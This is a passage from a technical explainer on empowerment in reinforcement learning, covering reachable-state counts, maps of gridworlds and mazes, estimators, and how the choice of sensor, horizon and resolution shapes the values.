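$$I(A^n; S_n \mid r) \ge H(A^n \mid r) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A^n \mid S_n, r)\right],$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over sequences and outcomes. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the sequence minus the uncertainty that the network fails to remove. No network can guess better than the true probabilities allow, so the right-hand side is a lower bound, and it is exact if the network has learned those probabilities. A second network searches for the action probabilities that make the bound as high as possible.

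They compared their method with exact values in rooms of at most 400 states at a horizon of five. The learned method received only images of 20 × 20 pixels, but its maps peaked in the same places as the exact ones. For a world of two rooms, they report a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. If R² measures how closely the values agree, these figures mean the method ranked the cells almost perfectly but got the scale or level somewhat wrong. The error could go in either direction, because the published estimate comes from a function they fitted to the learned quantities by least squares, and a fitted value can land above or below the bound.

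The test covers only small, static rooms. Mohamed and Rezende also used the method in worlds with flowing lava and with a predator, where they had no exact values to compare against and judged the method by whether the agent behaved sensibly.

### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

Exact counting is still used in small deterministic worlds. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) counts reachable states in a grid with five actions, at horizons from 1 to 32 steps, and uses the results as rewards to prepare agents for later tasks. The paper leaves efficient estimation in larger worlds to future work.

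For machines with continuous positions and speeds, a common approach replaces the count with something like a volume. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions as small pushes whose effects are proportional to their size, chooses them from a bell-shaped distribution, adds sensor noise to keep the capacity finite, and divides a fixed budget of effort among the directions in which the pushes have the most effect. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets the result as the largest volume of final states that the agent can achieve. This estimate can be too high or too low. Because it assumes proportional effects, it would include positions on the far side of a nearby wall and would miss a latch that opens only under a hard push.

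Learned estimators still often work by predicting actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that predicts which action took the agent from one state to the next. The network may predict poorly, and the agent may not choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity. Both errors lower the estimate, and their effects add up. Better training removes only the prediction error.

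Song and colleagues estimate the influence of language-model agents from records of their behaviour. Their method, EELMA, learns to distinguish the observation that actually followed from unrelated ones. It does this both with and without knowledge of the agent's action, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much the action mattered. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates ranked states much as direct calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The training objective for each score is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

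EELMA also differs from the count because it measures the influence an agent exercises through its next action, not its potential influence. Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions.

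## Reading empowerment maps of grids and mazes

An empowerment map shades each cell of a grid or maze according to the empowerment of an agent that starts there. In a deterministic world, a reader can convert each shade back into the number of cells the agent can reach. The first illustrations of empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005, were maps of this kind.

### The open grid

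On the endless grid, an agent with five actions can be in a cell after exactly n steps if the cell is at most n moves away, because it can spend any spare steps waiting. The starting cell is 0 moves away. Four cells are one move away, eight are two moves away, and in general 4d cells are d moves away. They form the outline of a diamond around the start. Adding the outlines up to distance n gives the formula quoted earlier:

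$$1 + \sum_{d=1}^{n} 4d = 1 + 4\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{2} = 2n^2 + 2n + 1.$$

This is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. The formula also equals (n + 1)² + n². The first term is the earlier count for an agent that can't wait. The second is the number of cells of the other chessboard colour, which the agent reaches by waiting once and moving n − 1 times.

The map of this grid is flat. If the agent starts three cells further to the right, the whole diamond moves three cells to the right and contains as many cells as before. Any variation in a map must therefore come from something that makes places differ, such as a wall or a movable object.

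The outer walls of a room are enough to make empowerment vary between cells. In a closed room of 5 × 5 cells, an agent in the centre can reach 13 cells in two steps, as many as it could without walls. From the middle of one side it can reach 9, and from a corner only 6. The map is darkest in the centre, at 3.70 bits, and lightest in the corners, at 2.58 bits.

### The 10 × 10 maze

The 2005 maze has 100 cells, with thin walls between some of them. The agent moves as it does on the open grid, except that it stays in place if it tries to move into a wall. Its sensor gives its position. Klyubin and colleagues published maps for four horizons, with darker shades for higher empowerment, and gave the lowest and highest values on each map. The table converts these values into numbers of reachable cells.

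| Steps | Empowerment in the maze | Cells reachable from the lightest cell | Cells reachable from the darkest cell | Cells reachable on the open grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 | 46 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 | 85 | 221 |

The published figure of 4.50 bits can't be exactly right. Empowerment here must be the logarithm of a whole number of reachable cells, but log₂ 22 is 4.46 and log₂ 23 is 4.52. The error is probably due to rounding or a misprint, and it doesn't change how the map looks.

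In the one-step map, the shade of a cell depends only on how many of its sides are open. A dead end has 1 bit, because the agent can only wait or go back the way it came. A cell with two open sides has 1.58 bits, one with three has 2 bits, and one with four has 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the map has five different values, but it has at most four. A fifth value, 0 bits, would require a cell with walls on all four sides, and the lowest value in this maze is 1 bit.

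A one-step map can make very different places look alike. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a small closed room can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. For example, an agent in the centre of a room of 3 × 3 cells can reach five cells in one step, the same number as in the open. In two steps it can reach 9 cells in the room, compared with 13 in the open. In five steps it can still reach only 9 in the room, compared with 61 in the open.

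At two steps, the light cells are at the ends of narrow passages. From the darkest cell, the agent can reach all 13 cells that it could reach on the open grid. At five steps, a cell's shade reflects the layout of the neighbourhood around it. From the lightest cell, the agent can reach 11 cells, as many as from the middle of a long corridor without side branches. At ten steps, it can reach 85 of the 100 cells from the darkest cell and about 23 from the lightest. If the horizon were long enough for the agent to reach every cell from any starting point, the map would be flat again.

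Shades can be compared only within one map, because Klyubin and colleagues scaled each map separately. The lightest cell at ten steps has about 4.5 bits, which is more than the darkest cell has at two steps. The logarithm also makes large differences look small. Each additional bit doubles the number of reachable cells. The darkest and lightest cells of the five-step map differ by about two bits, so an agent can reach about four times as many cells from the darkest as from the lightest.

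### Pits and predators

An *absorbing* state is one that the agent can't leave, like the trap described earlier, so its empowerment is zero at every horizon.

A pit may hardly lower the empowerment of the cells around it. Suppose one cell of the open grid is a pit and the horizon is two steps. An agent standing beside the pit can still fall in, which counts as one outcome. It loses only the cell directly across the pit, which leaves 12 outcomes instead of 13, or 3.58 bits instead of 3.70. From cells that don't border the pit, the count stays at 13. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment won't step into the pit, but the values it compares hardly differ until it stands at the edge.

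In a footnote, Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death in the same way. If all actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, empowerment drops to zero at that point, and the empowerment of earlier states will reflect the danger. They didn't compute a map with a predator.

How much the danger lowers empowerment depends on whether the model has one death state or several. Suppose a predator moves by a fixed rule, and an agent that could otherwise reach 13 cells in two steps can now reach only 8 of them alive. If all deaths lead to the same state, the agent can reach 9 states and its empowerment is 3.17 bits. If the model instead had a separate death state for each of the other 5 cells, the agent could reach 13 states and its empowerment would be 3.70 bits, the same as without the predator.

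The count also leaves out what the agent can do after the horizon. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, compares two states that have the same three-step empowerment because the agent can reach equally many states from each in three steps. From one of them, every reachable state is a dead end, while from the other the agent's options keep growing.

### Average distance and centrality

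Klyubin and colleagues compared their maze maps with a standard measure for navigation, the average length of the shortest path from a cell to every other cell. An agent that might have to go anywhere in the maze would do best to wait where this average is low. The map of average distances resembled the maps of empowerment over several steps. In a plot of all 100 cells, those with higher ten-step empowerment tended to have lower average distances. The researchers describe the two quantities as "roughly anti-correlated" and give no coefficient.

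Some connection is inevitable, because both quantities come from the same counts. Let N be the number of cells in the maze and Nₖ(r) the number within k moves of cell r. A cell that is d moves away from r is missing from the first d of the counts N₀, N₁, N₂ and so on. Adding up the missing cells at every horizon therefore gives the total distance, and

$$\text{average distance from } r = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \ge 0}\bigl(N - N_k(r)\bigr).$$

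For example, in the corridor of seven cells, an agent in the middle cell can reach 1, 3, 5 and 7 cells within 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. This leaves 6, 4, 2 and 0 cells out of reach, which add up to 12. Dividing by the 6 other cells gives an average distance of 2. N-step empowerment is the logarithm of just one of these counts of reachable cells. It will follow the average distance closely if cells with a high count at the chosen horizon also have high counts at the others.

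Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested the connection in larger worlds in a 2008 paper, which the 2017 thesis reprints. They drew each world as a network whose nodes are states and whose links are actions that lead from one state to another. They then computed the *closeness centrality* of the nodes. In the form they used, this is one divided by the average distance from a node to all the others, so a central node has a high value.

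Their first world was an endless grid with a box that the agent can push and sense. Empowerment is higher near the box because the box's final position also counts. An average over all states doesn't exist in an endless grid, so the researchers started with the agent on top of the box and built networks from every state it could reach in 20, 25 or 30 actions. The largest network had 419,121 states. Centrality values from networks of different sizes were almost proportional, which suggested that the cut-off introduced little distortion.

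They then plotted centrality against empowerment at three, five and seven steps for each starting position relative to the box. Empowerment stayed constant while centrality varied when the box was out of reach, but the two rose together once it was within reach. The researchers call the correlation very strong, but they support this with plots and report no coefficient.

The choice of starting state could have biased this test, because a network grown outward from one state tends to have that state near its centre, and the starting state here had the agent on the box. Anthony later grew the network from two other positions, with the agent some distance from the box. The centrality values shifted, but the pattern in the plots stayed the same, so the choice of starting state is less likely to have produced the result.

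The second world was a random *scale-free* network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have a great many links and most have only a few. The links between web pages form a similar network. The researchers started with three linked nodes and added the rest one at a time, linking each to three existing nodes with a preference for those that already had many links. They then counted the nodes within n links of a node, which equals the n-step count if the agent may wait.

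Two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality among the more central nodes, and three-step empowerment correlated more strongly still. Among the less central nodes, two-step values hardly differed, a problem that Anthony calls "blindness". At seven steps, the central nodes instead had nearly equal values, because almost the whole network was within reach. The count at a single horizon can track centrality well in such a network, probably because the paths are short. Only a few horizons distinguish the nodes, so a single well-chosen one accounts for much of the difference in average distance.

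The researchers described the comparison as a "sanity check" on empowerment. They expected that a version of centrality restricted to a node's neighbourhood would have given a similar correlation.

### Why a local count can't establish global position

An agent's n-step empowerment depends only on what lies within n steps of it, so it is the same in two worlds that differ only beyond that distance. The following example has a horizon of two steps.

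A 5 × 5 room opens, in the middle of one wall, onto a straight corridor five cells long. At the far end of the corridor, a locked door leads to the fifth cell along one side of a 10 × 10 hall. The table compares an agent in the centre of the room with one in the middle of the corridor.

| Start | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment | Average distance, door locked | Average distance, door open |
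|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2.9 moves | 12.3 moves |
| Middle of the corridor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 5.6 moves | 9.0 moves |

While the door is locked, the centre of the room has both the higher empowerment and the lower average distance. Opening the door gives the middle of the corridor the lower average distance, because it is closer to the 100 cells of the hall. Neither empowerment value changes, because the nearest hall cell is three steps from the middle of the corridor, beyond the horizon. A horizon of three would include that cell, but a longer corridor would exclude it again, so the same construction works for any fixed horizon.

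Anthony gives an example with dozens of boxes spread evenly over the middle of a grid. Centrality would be highest in the middle of the arrangement. But empowerment with a short horizon would have many equal peaks, one near each box, because the agent can move only the nearest box within that horizon.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues concluded that the link between empowerment and global properties can't hold in general. They suspected that it requires a world that is much the same throughout, without regions where different rules apply. They left open which worlds meet this requirement and knew of not even a partial answer.

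### What the 2026 theorems prove

In an October 2026 preprint, Ji and colleagues set out to prove a formal link between empowerment and centrality. Their version of empowerment uses skills and a random stopping time. After each step, the run continues with a fixed probability γ. With γ = 0.5 a run lasts one step on average, and with γ = 0.95 it lasts 19.

Each skill gives a probability distribution over the states in which the run may end. Ji and colleagues treat these distributions as points in a space and measure how far apart they are by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

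$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows as p favours outcomes that q treats as unlikely. Their main theorem states that

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \min_q\,\max_p\,D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where p ranges over all the distributions that the agent can produce from r, and q over all distributions. The best q is the centre of the set of reachable distributions, because its greatest divergence from any of them is as small as possible. Empowerment is that greatest divergence, so it works like the radius of the set.

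The same formula holds for the original definition because it follows from a general theorem about channel capacity. In a deterministic world with K reachable states, the agent can make any one of them certain. The divergence of a certain outcome s from q is log₂ (1/q(s)). To minimize the largest divergence, q must give every reachable state probability 1/K, so the radius is log₂ K. Ji and colleagues' theorem thus extends the idea of counting reachable states to noisy worlds.

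The centre in this theorem is a distribution over final states, not the cell where the agent starts. On the open grid with two steps, it gives each of the 13 cells in the diamond the same probability. A state has high empowerment if the distributions reachable from it are spread widely, which differs from being few moves from all other states.

A second result relates empowerment to how many runs from r an agent needs, on average, to end in a particular state. The number needed when the agent picks a skill at random each time is divided by the number needed when it always uses one skill suited to that state. Empowerment equals the average logarithm of this ratio when the skills are chosen to make that average as large as possible. On the open grid with two steps, an agent that chooses at random among 13 sequences, one for each cell, needs 13 runs on average to end in a given cell. With the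 right sequence it needs one, and log₂ 13 is again 3.70 bits. The ratio is between numbers of runs, not moves, so this result doesn't turn empowerment into an average distance either. An appendix has a version based on the time that one continuous run takes, but it applies to a related quantity in which the agent keeps choosing new skills.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the theorems with small gridworlds. In a 5 × 5 room, empowerment is highest in the centre, as it is in the two-step count. In an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with a doorway, empowerment is high in the doorway and in the middle of each side for short runs, but highest in the doorway for long runs.

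The plain count can produce the same shift. Take two rooms of 5 × 5 cells that share a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle. An agent in the doorway can reach 9 cells in two steps, and an agent in the centre of a room can reach 13. In five steps, the agent in the doorway can reach 39 cells and the other only 30, because it needs three moves to get to the doorway.

In another world, the agent can enter parts of a 5 × 5 grid only while carrying a key, which lies at the top of a hallway. A program that learned to seek high empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. The middle cell has a higher value with the key than without it, so a map of this world needs two values for every cell. The values in these experiments are approximate and can be too low, because the program considered only a sample of the possible skills.

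The theorems answer only part of the older question. They show in what sense empowerment measures centrality, but they hold for every starting state in every world that fits the model, so they don't identify the worlds in which a local count follows average distance. The counterexample with the hall still applies to the count. Ji and colleagues' version has no sharp horizon, so opening the door would change the values at once, though the hall would matter little if runs were short. The preprint also connects empowerment with an agent's ability to adapt to later tasks, which is a separate question from the agent's position on the map.

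### An agent that changes the map

Usually the map stays fixed while the agent moves. But an agent that can change its surroundings can raise its empowerment without moving. Suppose a block fills cell 4 of the seven-cell corridor and the agent stands in cell 3. It can step left, step right, wait, or dig away a block directly to its right. The horizon is two steps, and only the agent's final position counts.

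The agent can reach four cells in two steps: 1, 2 and 3, and cell 4 if it digs first. If it digs now, it can reach five cells in the two steps after that. If it steps left instead, it can reach three. An agent that chooses the action leading to the highest empowerment will dig, although no one has given it the goal of opening the corridor.

Salge and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to a three-dimensional block world. They gave the agent an exact model of how its actions affect the world and let it choose actions by their estimated effect on empowerment. In the first of three experiments, they varied the agent's body and abilities, and agents with different bodies left behind recognisably different structures. In the second, an agent facing a hazard first secured its survival and then altered the world so that more of it was accessible. In the third, randomness in the sampling method led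 agents to deal with the same surroundings in different ways.

Only the agent's final location counted, so rearranging blocks could raise empowerment only by changing where the agent could go. This helps to explain why the results depended on the agent's body. The researchers introduce the work with beaver dams and beehives, but they call their results simple and exploratory, and they didn't compare the structures with anything animals build.

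### What the maps are evidence for

The choice of world, actions, sensor and horizon determines an empowerment map, so anyone who repeats the count with the same choices will get the same map. The maps illustrate a definition and don't test any claim about how animals, people or machines behave. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that they believed empowerment finds "intuitively interesting places in the world". The maze supports this to the extent that a person would also pick its dark cells as well connected, but it provides no evidence that a person or an animal in the maze would go to them.

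The block world adds an agent that acts, but the researchers programmed it to seek empowerment. Its behaviour therefore shows what such a rule leads to, not whether evolution has produced anything like it. In 2013 Salge and colleagues wrote that support for the biological hypothesis would require evidence that empowerment predicts what organisms do in comparable situations and that people prefer states with high empowerment. Their 2014 paper cites a study of a control task in which participants associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

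## Choosing the sensor, the resolution and the horizon

The number of reachable states depends on which outcomes count as different. A researcher has to decide what the sensor measures, whether to read it only at the end or at every step, and how many steps to look ahead. In a continuous world, the researcher must also decide how close two outcomes must be to count as the same. Each choice can change the empowerment values, and some can change which of two starting states has higher empowerment.

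### What the sensor reports

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid and computed five-step empowerment for four cases. The box was either fixed or pushable, and the sensor reported either the agent's position alone or the positions of both the agent and the box. An agent that walks into a fixed box stays where it is, while one that walks into a pushable box moves it one cell further on and takes its place. The table converts the published values into numbers of outcomes.

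| | Agent doesn't sense the box | Agent senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere (61 outcomes) | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to 221 outcomes) |

A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby by blocking movement. An agent next to the box can't enter its cell, and walking around it takes two extra moves, which puts the fourth and fifth cells in that direction out of reach. This leaves 58 of the usual 61 cells. Sensing the box doesn't increase empowerment, because its position is the same after every action sequence.

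A pushable box never stops the agent, so if the sensor leaves the box out, the empowerment map is as flat as it would be without one. If the sensor includes the box, each outcome is the agent's position paired with the box's. The number of reachable pairs is highest when the agent starts on top of the box. To push it from there, the agent has to step off and then back on. The following totals count the pairs reachable within five steps.

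| Final position of the box | Number of such positions | Agent positions for each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 1 | 61 | 61 |
| One cell away in a straight line | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| Three cells away in a straight line | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Four cells away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diagonal from the start | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The total is 221 arrangements, and the base-2 logarithm of 221 matches the published maximum of 7.79 bits. An agent that can't sense the box can bring about the same 221 arrangements, but it can distinguish only 61 outcomes. As Salge and colleagues point out, the better sensor lets the agent tell apart states it could already create, without letting it create more.

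A coarser sensor loses no empowerment if it still distinguishes all the reachable outcomes that the finer sensor does. This holds with the fixed box, because the agent's position determines the whole outcome. With the pushable box, it holds only where the agent can't reach the box. Csaky shows that, in general, the loss can't exceed the largest uncertainty about the finer reading that can remain once the coarser reading is known. For an agent that starts on the box, the same final cell can occur with as many as 11 box positions, so the bound is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. The actual loss is 7.79 − 5.93 = 1.86 bits.

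The choice of sensor also affects what an agent that seeks empowerment will do. Salge and colleagues suggest choosing the sensor with this in mind, for example by giving an agent only a location sensor if it should concentrate on changing its location. If a sensor reports many things the agent can easily switch, those things can dominate the count of reachable states even if they are irrelevant to any goal.

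One could instead choose the sensor that gives the highest empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this in an experiment that Salge and colleagues describe. An agent moves on a grid where the concentration of a marker substance falls with distance from the centre. It has several detectors at fixed positions relative to its body, and its sensor state is the identity of the detector with the highest reading. An evolutionary algorithm arranged the detectors to maximise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector. When the agent started some way from the centre, the detectors clustered around the centre's location. When it started further away, they formed a line that registered only a direction. The best sensor therefore depended on the starting place, so this method is unsuitable for a map that compares starting places.

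The choice of sensor may change how a simulated flock behaves. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 125 agents move at constant speed, and each steers to maximise its empowerment over its own heading. The flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach, and the flock stayed together and flew in one direction. The newer paper concludes that the choice of sensor matters, but the two models also differ in how the agents move and how the programs score the agents' futures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect.

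### The end state or the whole path

The trajectory version mentioned earlier reads the sensor after every step, not just after the last action, and treats the whole series of readings as the output. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, the proof given earlier applies without change:

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_n \mid r) = \log_2(\text{number of distinct sensor trajectories}).$$

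A *sensor trajectory* is the list of sensor states from the first step to the last. Two trajectories are different if their states differ at any step, even if they end in the same state.

A ring of three cells shows how much the two counts can differ. The agent in the ring can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or wait. We can compare this agent with one at the end of the seven-cell corridor, which can step left, step right or wait. Both agents sense their position and have a horizon of three steps.

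| Start | End states | Empowerment over the end state | Trajectories | Empowerment over the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell of the loop | 3 | 1.58 bits | 27 | 4.75 bits |
| End of the corridor | 4 | 2.00 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |

In the loop, the three actions always lead to three different cells, so each of the 27 action sequences produces its own trajectory. In the corridor, pushing against the end wall looks the same as waiting, which leaves 13 trajectories. The corridor has more end states and the loop has more trajectories, so the two measures rank the starting points in opposite orders. Each step added to the horizon triples the number of trajectories in the loop, while the number of end states there stays at three.

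The right count depends on whether the route matters. A removal firm cares where the furniture ends up, so it would count end states. A pianist would count routes, because the order of the notes is the result and the final position of the hands hardly matters. Klyubin and colleagues mentioned a related "interleaved" version in 2008, in which the readings begin before the actions are over, but they didn't use it. Salge and colleagues warn that such a version partly measures how varied the action sequences are, as well as their effects on the world. In the loop, it measures only that variety, because every sequence adds to the count.

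The sensor reading can also come later than the last action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) considers runs of fixed duration in which the agent acts for only part of the time, and measures how much those actions influence the final state. With a complete sensor in a deterministic world, a pause can lower the count but can't raise it, because each state the agent has reached leads to exactly one later state. If the agent can roll a ball to any of ten places in a bowl, there are ten outcomes at first, but only one once the ball has settled at the bottom. With an incomplete sensor, a pause can also raise the count by giving a hidden effect time to show up in the reading.

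### How far to look ahead

Empowerment in a maze *saturates*, meaning it becomes the same in every cell, once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from any starting point. In a maze of 100 connected cells, no shortest route needs more than 99 moves. With a horizon of 100 steps, the example Salge and colleagues use, every cell therefore has an empowerment of 6.64 bits if the agent can wait. The count is still correct, but the agent can't use it to choose between cells.

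A sensor that records every past action, like the log in the earlier example, also gives every starting point the same empowerment, but at the other upper limit, n log₂ |A|. With five actions and five steps, that is 11.6 bits. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment may be the same everywhere when there are far more sensor states than action sequences, or far fewer, because the smaller of the two numbers can then determine the value at every starting point.

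Salge and colleagues use the term "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for the problem that an agent that knows everything and can do everything has no reason to value one situation above another. The name refers to the gods in the Trojan War, who intervened through human fighters with limited knowledge and power. Salge and colleagues conclude that a useful empowerment map requires limits on what the agent can sense and do, but they leave open how to choose those limits.

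Empowerment can still differ between cells when the horizon is long. Suppose a ledge divides the 100 cells into 60 upper and 40 lower ones, and the agent can jump down but can't climb back up. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach all 100 cells from above, which gives 6.64 bits. From below it can reach at most 40, which gives 5.32 bits, however long the horizon. A short horizon would miss this difference except near the ledge. Long horizons are therefore good for finding losses that the agent can't undo, while short ones are better for finding differences that a few extra moves would remove.

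One way to check for saturation is to compare the values with their upper limits, log₂ |S| and n log₂ |A|. If most cells are close to either limit, their values can differ only a little. Another way is to extend the horizon by one step. If the agent can wait and the set of reachable world states doesn't grow, it never will, because any new state would have to be one step from a state already in the set. This test has to use world states because the number of reachable sensor states can stay constant for several steps, for example while the agent is pressing a button that opens a door, and then rise.

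A short horizon has the opposite weakness, as the example with the corridor and the hall showed. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues described the horizon as the foresight of the measure. On a uniform grid, each doubling of the horizon adds only about two bits of empowerment. They note that empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent can move. Computing the map at several horizons can therefore show roughly how far away such features are.

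Schneider and colleagues combine several horizons in one number, which they call *discounted empowerment*. Their gridworld map was mostly uniform at 32 steps, so they added up the values for all horizons and gave longer ones less weight:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda^{\,n-1}\,\mathfrak{E}_n(r).$$

Here N is the longest horizon and λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. In the seven-cell corridor, an agent can reach all seven cells in six steps from anywhere, so six-step empowerment is 2.81 bits in every cell. With λ = 0.5 and N = 6, discounted empowerment is 4.06 for the middle cell and 2.83 for the end cells. The difference comes from the shorter horizons, where the agent can reach more cells from the middle than from either end.

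Schneider and colleagues argue that discounting removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment, but the researcher still has to choose λ, which determines how much the distant future counts. The discounted sum also no longer corresponds to a number of reachable states, because it adds the capacities of different channels. However, they report that agents trained in their gridworld to seek empowerment over long horizons adapted to later tasks with little data.

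A long horizon causes a different problem if the agent can't stop safely. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, measure how much space a robot can reach without colliding. If they simulate the robot's movements for too long, every path may end in a collision, but if they simulate too short a time, the paths reveal little about the surroundings. They suggest using the time the robot needs to stop from its highest speed, which they present as a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments.

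### How finely to divide a continuous world

Suppose a robot on a straight track can move any distance up to one metre to the left or right, with no randomness. If its sensor reports the exact position, it can reach infinitely many sensor states. Dividing the track into cells makes the count finite, but the count then depends on the cell width. The robot can reach 20 cells if they are 10 cm wide, 200 if they are 1 cm wide, and 2,000 if they are 1 mm wide, which gives an empowerment of 4.32, 7.64 and 10.97 bits respectively. Each halving of the width adds one bit, so empowerment grows without limit as the cells shrink. Salge and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an exact real number can store an unlimited amount of information.

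One remedy is to choose a fixed cell size. This preserves the simple count, but the cell edges can create differences that don't exist in the world. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0, the agent can reach 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent seems to have 0 bits of empowerment at 1.0 and 1 bit at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. The difference would be genuine if the agent's own sensor rounded positions this way.

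With very small cells, every starting point gets the same value, as Jung and colleagues found with exact positions. Salge and colleagues also discuss adjusting the cells so that each contains about the same number of observed results. They warn that the cells must then be the same for all starting states, because values based on different cells aren't comparable.

A second remedy is to assume that the sensor is noisy. Results that are close together then become hard to tell apart wherever they lie, so there are no artificial edges. Noise alone isn't enough to keep the value finite, because an agent with unlimited strength could place its results so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. The usual method therefore also limits the average power of the actions. In the simplest case, where the sensor reading is the action plus bell-shaped noise, empowerment is

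$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right),$$

where P is the limit on the average square of the action and N is the average square of the noise. If P is 15 times N, empowerment is 2 bits, as if the agent could choose reliably among four outcomes. The result depends on both assumptions. Salge and colleagues say that they chose this form of power limit because it makes the problem solvable, and that other limits are probably more realistic for robots.

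Daubt and Redder use a third method, which replaces entropy with *differential entropy*, its counterpart for continuous variables:

$$h(Y) = -\int f(y)\,\log f(y)\,dy.$$

Here f is the probability density of Y. Differential entropy is largest when Y is spread evenly over the available region, and it then equals the logarithm of the region's volume. Daubt and Redder define the empowerment of a deterministic agent as the largest differential entropy it can give to its final state. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the volume of the reachable region instead of the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

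The logarithm of the reachable area changes with the unit of measurement and can be negative, so it isn't the number of bits that the agent can send to its sensor. An area of 0.1 square metres has a base-2 logarithm of −3.32, but the same area is 1,000 square centimetres, which has a logarithm of 9.97. Changing the unit adds the same amount to the logarithm for every starting state, so their ranking stays the same.

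The unit of volume can matter when empowerment is combined with another quantity. Daubt and Redder multiply a robot's reward for approaching its target by log(cV), where V is the safely reachable volume and c is a constant they choose. Changing c has the same effect as changing the unit of volume. In tests on 100 maps, a simulated drone succeeded in 82% of runs without the extra factor, 89% with c = 10, 92% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 0.5. The average time to clear the obstacle rose from 6.56 seconds without the factor to between 6.91 and 7.77 seconds with it. Daubt and Redder describe the study as preliminary and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

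To justify their definition, they add a little noise to a deterministic system, with the same strength in every state. They argue that empowerment is then the differential entropy of the noise-free outcome minus a term that depends only on the noise. Since this term is the same for all states, it doesn't affect how they rank by empowerment. The argument is sound as an approximation for very small noise. If the noise is stronger, the shape of the set of reachable outcomes matters as well as its volume.

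For example, suppose an agent can reach a strip 10 metres long and 1 cm wide from one starting point, and a square with 1-metre sides from another. The table shows how many cells of a square grid each region covers if its edges line up with the grid.

| Width of the cells | Strip | Square | Empowerment of the square minus that of the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 | 1 | −3.32 bits |
| 10 cm | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |
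| 1 cm | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.32 bits |
| 1 mm | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.32 bits |

The strip ranks higher with coarse cells because it is long, but the square ranks higher with fine cells because its area is ten times as large. Once the cells are no wider than the strip, the difference stays at log₂ 10, the value that the volume method gives directly. Sensor noise has an effect similar to that of coarse cells. If the sensor's error in each direction has a standard deviation of 30 cm, the strip offers at least 3 bits and the square less than 2, even though the square has the larger volume.

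Some comparisons between states hold at every resolution. If the region reachable from one state contains the region reachable from another, the first region covers at least as many cells at any cell width. A state from which every action sequence leads to the same point always has zero empowerment. In other cases, the ranking of two states is stable under further refinement only if the cells are already small compared with the narrowest parts of both regions and the regions have different volumes.

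Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose rules for reporting empowerment values. They want to compare how much control different machines achieve per unit of energy, and the comparison is meaningless if one machine has a finer sensor model than another. They ask researchers to state the horizon, and to state the resolution or noise model and keep it the same for all the systems they compare. Researchers should also say whether the output is the agent's own observation or the full state of the world, which a simulator can supply but a real machine usually can't sense.

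## What to do when outcomes are noisy

When outcomes depend on chance, a state can be reachable in two senses. A *possible state* is a sensor state that some action sequence reaches with probability above zero, and a *surely reachable state* is one that some action sequence reaches with probability one. The reachable set defined earlier contains the possible states.

In a deterministic world, the number of possible states, the number of surely reachable states, and 2 to the power of the empowerment in bits are all equal. The first two are equal because every probability is 0 or 1, and the third equals them because empowerment is the logarithm of the count. With noise, all three can differ. Jung and colleagues informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states that an agent can bring about. This effective number is the third of the three, and with noise it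 need not be a whole number.

### Examples that separate the three numbers

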